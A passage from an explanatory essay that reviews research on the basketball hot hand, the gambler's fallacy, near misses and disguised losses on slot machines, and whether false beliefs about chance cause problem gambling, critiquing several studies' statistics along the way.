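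Miller and Sanjurjo argue that their estimates are more likely to be too low, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot. For example, a player might be hot a quarter of the time, making 65 per cent of his shots when hot and 45 per cent otherwise. If his hot spells last for many shots, there is an even chance that he is hot after three hits, so he makes 55 per cent of his next shots. After three misses he is probably not hot, and he makes 47 per cent. The measured gap is 8 points, although he is 20 points better when hot.

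Both arguments can be true. A small sample can exaggerate the gap between a player's shooting percentage after hits and after misses, and even an exact measurement of that gap would understate how much the player improves when hot.

### Streaks in games and contests

In games, opponents guard a player more closely once he has scored a few times, and he may also attempt harder shots. If a hot hand raises his chance of scoring by five percentage points but closer guarding and harder shots lower it by five, his shooting percentage will not change. The 1985 finding that players did worse after several hits disappeared when later researchers accounted even partly for the defence and the location of the shot.

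Free throws avoid these problems because nobody guards the shooter and the distance is fixed. But pooling good and poor shooters creates a false hot hand, just as pooling cautious and risk-taking gamblers can create false winning streaks. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (Nathaniel, 2026) describes a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes that accounted for each player's ability. It found that, over a full NBA season, players were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to make the second free throw after making the first than after missing it.

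*Exploring the 'Hot Hand' in Basketball*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by the economists Lantis and Nesson of 9,160 shots from the Three-Point Contests of 1986 to 2019. Players who had just made a shot were about 5 percentage points more likely to make the next one from the same place, but an earlier streak made no difference after they moved to another of the five shooting positions.

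A player who has found the right aim from one spot may simply be repeating it, which is a narrower ability than the general hot hand that fans have in mind. The Cornell results do not fit this explanation well, because those players moved after every shot and still had a corrected gap of 13 percentage points. Either the effect can persist after a small change of position, or chance inflated the Cornell figure.

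An analysis of real games also found shooting streaks, but only rarely, according to Scientific American's *The 'Hot Hand' Is a Real Basketball Phenomenon, but It Is Rare*. If only a few players are streaky, or if players are streaky only now and then, the average effect across the league will be close to zero and a poor guide to any particular player.

### The latest seasons

Recent work often assumes that the hot hand exists. *Longitudinal Bayesian networks for assessing team performance in the National Basketball Association* (2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Calvo and colleagues and gives each team a hidden state, hot or cold, that can change from game to game. The model requires a team to shoot better when it is hot. It may be useful for forecasting, but it cannot test whether hot spells exist because it assumes they do.

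Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, examined 7,054 regular-season NBA games from 2019–20 to 2024–25. They found that teams won 54.5 per cent of games played immediately after a win. Because a process without memory would give 50 per cent, they took this as a sign that winning makes another win more likely. But differences in strength between teams could produce the same figure without any momentum. If half the teams always had a 65 per cent chance of winning and the other half a 35 per cent chance, teams would win exactly 54.5 per cent of games that followed a win.

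Their other test avoids this mistake by shuffling each team's results within a season. Winning streaks of up to four games were about as common as in the shuffled seasons, while streaks of six were about 15 per cent more common. Long losing streaks were not clearly more common than chance would produce. The excess of long winning streaks could come from momentum, an easy stretch of the schedule or a spell without injuries. It also concerns team results over several weeks, so it does not show whether individual players have a hot hand.

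Within games, Bozhidarova and colleagues found that scoring runs by one team tend to be shorter than they would be if the order of the scores were shuffled. Oklahoma City's runs in its 2024–25 championship season were on average about 8 per cent shorter. This is because a team that scores normally gives its opponent the next chance. Scoring therefore tends to alternate between the teams, which a spectator who notices only the long runs will miss.

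### Whether fans expect too much

Even if players do have hot spells, fans may overrate them. Fans in the 1985 survey expected players to make the second free throw 8 percentage points more often after a hit than after a miss, about three times the gap Arkes found. For ordinary shots, they expected a gap of 19 points based on the previous shot alone. To produce a gap that large, a player who averages 50 per cent would have to shoot 72 per cent about half the time and 28 per cent the other half, and few players can be that erratic.

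The survey is weak evidence, as Ritzwoller and Romano point out, because the player was imaginary, the fans had nothing at stake, and the wording may have suggested that one hit makes another more likely. They consider all the existing measures of belief either flawed or impossible to compare directly with the shooting records.

In the 1985 Cornell experiment, the shooter and an observer each bet high or low before every shot. A high bet won 5 cents on a hit and lost 4 on a miss, while a low bet won 2 cents or lost 1, so betting high was better only if the chance of a hit was above one half. The researchers concluded that the bettors could not predict the shots, but they had tested each bettor separately, which made a modest ability hard to detect. When Miller and Sanjurjo combined the bets, they found that players hit about 7 percentage points more often when a bettor had predicted a hit.

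Bettors therefore knew something about the next shot, though not necessarily about streaks, since a shooter may sense other things before releasing the ball. The bets also do not show how large a hot hand they expected, because someone who thinks the chance of a hit is 51 per cent and someone who thinks it is 80 per cent will both bet high.

Semi-professional players also ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits in a row, and their rankings agreed well with the results of a shooting experiment they had not watched. However, players could rank their teammates accurately even if they thought every effect was three times its true size.

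Some professionals seem to react too strongly to their last shot. Scientific American reports on a study of hundreds of men and women in the top American leagues, who were much more likely to attempt another three-pointer after making one than after missing one. The researchers thought the players put too much weight on a single result. One hit is weak evidence that a player is hot. In the example of the player who is hot a quarter of the time, it raises the chance that he is hot from 25 per cent to only about 33 per cent.

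Stephen Curry, one of the best shooters in basketball history, has said that Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky, who conducted the 1985 study, "don't know what they're talking about at all". According to the science magazine Nautilus, he once made 105 three-pointers in a row after practice. The streak proves his skill but not that he has hot spells. A shooter with a constant 95 per cent chance of making each shot would need about 4,300 shots, on average, to produce such a run, and one with a constant 90 per cent chance would need about 640,000. Without Curry's usual practice record, nobody can tell whether the run was unusual for him.

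Ritzwoller and Romano suggest a controlled experiment in which observers estimate the chance of a hit before every shot and earn more for accurate forecasts. If the players took enough shots, researchers could then compare how much of a hot hand observers expect with how much the players have.

### From shots to dice

A player can have a hot hand only if something about the player, such as aim, confidence or tiredness, changes and stays changed for a while. Spectators cannot see this change directly, but a run of hits is reasonable evidence of it. A fair die has no such hidden state, so a gambler who has seen three sixes in a row cannot justify a bet on a fourth by pointing to Shooter 109.

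Rabin and Vayanos derived the hot-hand belief from a mistaken idea of luck, and basketball was the best-known example of the error they wanted to explain. If players really are somewhat streaky, fans could believe in the hot hand without a mistaken idea of luck, although such a mistake might explain why they overrate it. Better evidence for the theory has to come from cases where the true odds are known, such as coin tosses and lottery draws.

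## Whether mathematics, practice or the design of games changes the error

If gamblers expect reversals because they hold a false belief about small samples, a teacher should be able to correct it. If they have only seen short stretches of outcomes, they need to see longer ones. Watching unbroken blocks of 100 tosses weakened the habit of expecting reversals for at least a few minutes. If they are unsure whether outcomes are independent, they need good evidence that they are.

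In practice these remedies overlap. A lecturer who explains independence also gives an unsure student evidence for it, so a successful course would fit more than one theory of the error. Researchers can still use a course to test whether the belief changes, and whether betting changes with it.

### Courses in probability

When mathematicians worked out the theory of probability, around 1700, many scientists and reformers hoped it would cure people of gambling. *Does learning about the mathematics of gambling change gambling behavior?* (Williams and Connolly, 2006) tested this idea on 470 students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. In one group, 198 students took an introductory statistics course that spent half of its ten probability lectures on gambling odds. They also played roulette, craps or blackjack in four lab sessions and heard a lecture on gambling fallacies. Another 134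 students took the ordinary statistics course, and 138 were in history or sociology classes.

Six months after the courses ended, 348 of the students answered the same questionnaire they had filled in at the start. Those who had studied gambling odds were much better at calculating them. They also did much better on ten questions about gambling fallacies, improving by about one and a half times the typical spread of scores at the start. These questions covered luck, control and sample size as well as independence, so the improvement doesn't measure the gambler's fallacy alone.

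The ordinary statistics students improved no more than the historians and sociologists, although their course had covered the same probability theory. Students apparently don't apply the general idea of independence to a roulette wheel unless somebody shows them how. In the coin-guessing experiments, too, people who knew more probability were nearly as impressed by their own luck as everyone else.

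The lessons about gambling did not significantly change how much the students gambled. They spent about as much time and money on it as before, and 74 per cent gambled both before and after the course. The median student in the whole sample had spent an hour and a half and one dollar on gambling in the six months before the study, so most had little to cut back. But the 40 problem gamblers, whose gambling harmed them or others, did not change significantly either.

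Williams and Connolly did not assign students to courses at random, and some students seem to have chosen the gambling version because the subject interested them. The results were the same for the first class to take that version, before word of it had spread. Among the students who took it, neither their improvement in mathematics nor their grade predicted a change in their gambling. Those who came to disapprove of gambling spent less time on it, but the change in attitude explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

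Beliefs may have changed without betting changing because a player who learns that red is never due still loses the same share of each stake on average, and can go on playing for fun. Only someone who gambled or raised the stakes because a win seemed due has a new reason to stop. Williams and Connolly describe a 2004 experiment with a similar result, in which students who read a warning about false beliefs and the house edge learned its content but were just as likely to play roulette.

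Smith and Giroux (2022) compared 74 university students with and without knowledge of statistics and found that both groups gambled very little and had few problems. They also note that in laboratory studies, people who understand probability gamble in ways that make little sense given what they know. In a second paper, Smith and Giroux (2022) report that students who knew more statistics were less superstitious but more optimistic. Such comparisons cannot show the effect of teaching statistics, because students who choose the subject may already differ from those who don't.

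### Training people who gamble every week

University students who hardly gamble are poor subjects for testing a treatment for gambling. For *Training gamblers to re-think their gambling choices*, Armstrong, Rockloff and colleagues (2020) recruited 94 Americans who gambled at least weekly and said it had harmed them. Nearly half met the criteria for problem gambling. The researchers randomly assigned 46 of them to answer ten questions a week about common fallacies for four weeks, with an explanation after each answer and a chance to try again. The other 48 answered gambling trivia without feedback.

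The trained gamblers gave up some of their false beliefs, but so did the people who answered trivia. The trained group improved significantly more on only one of six measures, the belief that one can predict the outcome, where it improved by 4.4 points and the trivia group by 2.3. That result depended on a one-sided test, and with six comparisons one such difference could easily be luck.

Average weekly gambling fell from 231 to 163 minutes in the trained group and from 223 to 190 minutes in the control group. The difference between the two changes was not significant, and neither group spent significantly less money. Armstrong and colleagues present the trained group's drop as a benefit of the training. But people who join a study after a bad spell often improve anyway, and the comparison with the control group leaves little to credit to the training.

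Evidence on whether people who reason well resist the fallacy is also mixed. In *Fallacious Beliefs*, Leonard (2018) found that, among 266 adults, those who relied on intuition and reasoned poorly about probability held more gambling fallacies. But *Gambling-Specific Cognitions Are Not Associated With Either Abstract or Probabilistic Reasoning* describes a card-guessing experiment in which students with higher intelligence and better mental control were more prone to the gambler's fallacy. Part of the conflict may arise because a questionnaire has correct answers that a good reasoner can work out, while all guesses about the next card are equally likely to be right.

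### Where one sample ends and the next begins

Someone who expects a short sample to balance must have a sense of where the sample starts and stops. Rabin's urn model also requires a boundary, because earlier draws stop mattering once the urn is refilled. If people treat the next toss as the start of a new sample, the gambler's fallacy should weaken, and a casino or an experimenter could cause this without any teaching.

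In 2003, the psychologists Christopher Roney and Lana Trick reported that after seeing six coin tosses, people expected a reversal if the next toss was the seventh in the same block, but not if it was the first in a new block. In 2015, Roney and Sansone found that people expected a reversal after twelve tosses that ended THHH but not after twelve that ended HHHT, although both sequences had the same numbers of heads and tails.

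Choi, Kim and Son (2025), in *Gestalt approach and cognitive fallacies*, asked whether a break also weakens the opposite expectation, that a streak will continue. They showed 133 undergraduates videos of coin tosses and had them predict each one. On the critical trials, the students had just seen six outcomes such as HTHTTT. The next toss was either the seventh of the same trial or the first of a new one, and each student saw each arrangement eight times. Choi and colleagues sorted the students by how often they had predicted a repeat within the same trial.

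| Repeats predicted within the same trial | Students | Average within the same trial | Average in a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 32 | 30% | 50% |
| Exactly half | 36 | 50% | 52% |
| More than half | 65 | 75% | 55% |

They left out the middle group and found that both tendencies largely disappeared when a new trial began. The effect was very large by the usual measure (η² = 0.46, where 1 would mean it explained all the variation).

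But sorting people this way would produce nearly the same table even if they had all guessed at random. A random guesser predicts exactly four repeats in eight trials 27 per cent of the time, which would put 36 of the 133 students in the middle group, the number Choi and colleagues found. Random guessers who scored below half would average 31 per cent, and those above half would average 69 per cent. In the new trials every group would average about 50 per cent, because the earlier differences were luck. The only clear departures from random guessing are the size of the top group and its average of 75 per cent.

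Choi and colleagues accept that luck may have put some students in the wrong group, but the problem affects their main result. It is safer to compare all 133 students without sorting them. Their average prediction falls from 57 per cent within the same trial to 53 per cent in a new one, a drop small enough to be chance. A second task, modelled on Roney and Sansone's, has the same flaw. The unsorted average was 52 per cent after an unbroken run and 55 per cent after a broken one, so the break did not bring predictions closer to even.

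The students as a group also tended to favour repeats, which makes this a poor test of the gambler's fallacy. Choi and colleagues had not told them that the coin was fair, and people who don't know the odds often expect a streak to continue.

The case for grouping therefore rests mainly on the earlier experiments. If their results hold, they count against the view that gamblers are rational learners who doubt that tosses are independent, because a break between blocks gives no information about the coin. Grouping would also conflict with the remedy that Hahn and Warren's theory suggests, which is to let people see long streaks. Frequent breaks might make each toss feel like a fresh start, but they would also hide those streaks.

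### How the expectation changes with age

Young children tend to expect repeats, but by college age people tend to expect reversals, which suggests that ordinary schooling does not prevent the gambler's fallacy and might even encourage it. A child who doesn't know that a coin lands heads half the time has no reason to expect heads and tails to even out, and the adults watching the bingo cage generally expected reversals only if they knew its rate. If a school teaches that a coin lands heads half the time before it teaches that tosses are independent, pupils know enough to expect short sequences to balance, as in the law of small numbers, but not enough to see why they needn't.

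The theory that intuition reflects short sequences can also explain why the fallacy grows with age, since older children have seen more coin tosses and dice rolls. It less easily explains why the youngest children expect repeats, since they have seen few chance sequences. They would have to get that expectation elsewhere, perhaps from a world in which good things cluster.

Dorst's account fits the order of events well. A learner who first suspects that most processes are sticky will drop that idea faster than the idea that they are switchy, and so will go from expecting repeats to expecting reversals. But children of different ages also differ in memory, schooling and experience, so comparing them cannot show which theory is right. To test the theories, an experimenter would have to teach some children about fair coins earlier than others of the same age and see whose expectations changed.

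### Boards of past results

Many casinos display the last few spins on a screen beside the roulette table. These results don't help players predict the next spin, but they give even a player who has just sat down a short sample. Leaving zeros aside, a list of 20 spins has a 46 per cent chance of containing a run of five or more of one colour. Players who want a reason to bet will often find one in such a run, whether they expect it to end or continue.

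The length of the list probably matters, as it did in betting experiments, but a list doesn't necessarily lead players to bet on a reversal. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of casino records by Muto and colleagues, in which baccarat players bet on a result that had come up several times in a row and stopped betting on it once the run broke.

### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. Near misses are common even on an honest machine. With three reels and ten equally likely symbols on each, all three reels match 1 per cent of the time, and only the first two match 9 per cent of the time.

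In a game of skill such as darts, a near miss suggests that the player's aim is good and the next throw may hit. Two cherries on a slot machine don't help predict the next spin, but a player may react to them in the same way. Near misses might also keep people playing by rewarding them as a small win would, whatever they believe about the odds, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953.

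Researchers still often describe the effect as established. *Gambling and virtual reality* cites brain scans in which near misses activated some of the same reward areas as wins, and reports that near misses discourage gamblers more than plain losses do but also increase their desire to keep playing. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* summarises evidence that people play longer when near misses make up about 30 per cent of spins than when they make up 15 or 45 per cent. The proposed reason is that people don't come to associate rarer near misses with winning, while more frequent ones lose their appeal because they appear too often without a win.

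*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviews several decades of near-miss research and reports new experiments on pigeons and people. According to PhillyVoice, nearly 300 people bet 5 cents at a time on which half of a circle a spinning arrow would stop in. Near misses did not make the pigeons or the people play faster. The arrow game is much plainer than a slot machine. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak asks other researchers to repeat the test with problem gamblers. He also says casinos have plenty of other ways to keep people playing.

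A study of scratch cards may explain why the evidence conflicts. In *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave 138 people cards that included a win, then let them keep the money or risk all of it on another card. Finding two of the three jackpot symbols made people want to gamble more, but it did not change whether they risked the money. Stange and Dixon had registered their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes the negative result more credible. Near misses may well affect how gamblers feel, but the evidence that they prolong play is much weaker than their reputation suggests.

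### Losses that look like wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who stakes one cent on each of 20 lines and wins 5 cents on one of them has lost 15 cents, but the machine may still flash and play a tune. A player who judges by the lights and music will think wins are more common than they are.

Suppose that a slot machine pays more than the stake on 10 per cent of spins and a smaller amount on another 20 per cent, and plays winning sounds for every payout. The sounds then play on 30 per cent of spins, three times as often as the player comes out ahead. They also hide losing streaks. The chance that the next ten spins all lose money is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, while the chance that all ten are silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A player who would leave after a long losing streak will therefore rarely notice one, and a player who thinks that a win is due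 after a few losses will often seem to be right.

### False beliefs and gambling problems

Correcting false beliefs about chance has helped less than it should have if those beliefs were a main cause of problem gambling. Researchers long thought that the beliefs and problem gambling were strongly linked, but Leonard points out that most of the questionnaires used to show this also ask about symptoms, such as chasing losses. A person with a gambling problem would score high on them even with no false beliefs about the odds.

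*Distorted Beliefs about Luck and Skill and Their Relation to Gambling Problems* reports correlations of 0.43 to 0.51 between beliefs about luck and gambling problems in about 50 Dutch gamblers over six months. These correlations are sizeable, but the study used the Gambling Cognitions Inventory, one of the questionnaires that Leonard criticises.

Leonard and Robert Williams instead used ten questions that each have one right answer and do not mention symptoms. They had data on 4,121 adults in Ontario, about 94 per cent of whom stayed in the study for all five years. The table shows the average number of right answers.

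| Type of gambler | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Non-gambler | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Recreational | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| At risk | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Problem | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Pathological (the most severe) | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Average scores fall steadily as gambling becomes more serious, but the first and last rows differ by little more than one question in ten. In the first year, 10 per cent of the pathological gamblers got nine or ten answers right, compared with 7 per cent of the non-gamblers, so some people with severe problems understand the odds well. About two-thirds of problem gamblers in the study gave excitement or fun as a main reason for gambling, and only about half gave winning money.

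In the three-box experiment, Monson and colleagues found more uneven estimates among people with serious gambling problems. They also used a measure that didn't include symptoms, whether people had gambled in the past year, and it made no difference to the estimates. The error thus seems to be associated with gambling problems rather than with a taste for gambling.

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out which comes first. In Leonard and Williams's study, 55 people became problem gamblers for the first time in the second year. They had averaged 6.35 right answers the year before, compared with 6.92 for people who did not develop a problem. The gaps in the two later years were in the same direction, but with only 40 and 12 new problem gamblers, neither was statistically significant.

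Their wider analysis found links in both directions. People with more false beliefs tended to have more serious gambling problems a year later, although how many kinds of gambling they did, how often they gambled and how impulsive they were predicted this better. People who gambled more money or had a big win also tended to have more false beliefs later. But these models did not adjust for where people had started. Someone with both false beliefs and a gambling problem in the first year would probably still have both in the second, and would seem to confirm each prediction. The comparison of new problem gamblers avoids this difficulty, but it included few people.

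Leonard, Williams and McGrath (2021), in *Gambling Fallacies*, found the same two-way pattern in a national sample of 10,199 Canadians, 56 per cent of whom answered again a year later. They concluded that false beliefs contribute to gambling problems but are not the main cause. Serafim, Sans and Gunnoo (2026), in *Beyond cognitive distortions*, still regard it as unsettled whether beliefs or problems come first. They cite one study in which problems seemed to come first and another in which beliefs did. The second, *Cognitive distortions predict future gambling involvement* (Yakovenko, Hodgins and colleagues, 2016), also found that heavier gambling led to more false beliefs, according to Leonard.

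Among people in treatment, false beliefs about chance seem to matter even less. Koga, Shibasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Causal impact of gambling-related cognitive distortions on the severity of gambling disorder*, followed 100 male patients in Japan for a year. Their false beliefs declined during the first six months of treatment and then levelled off. Of the beliefs on the questionnaire, only a patient's belief that he could not stop gambling predicted how severe his problem would be at the end of the year.
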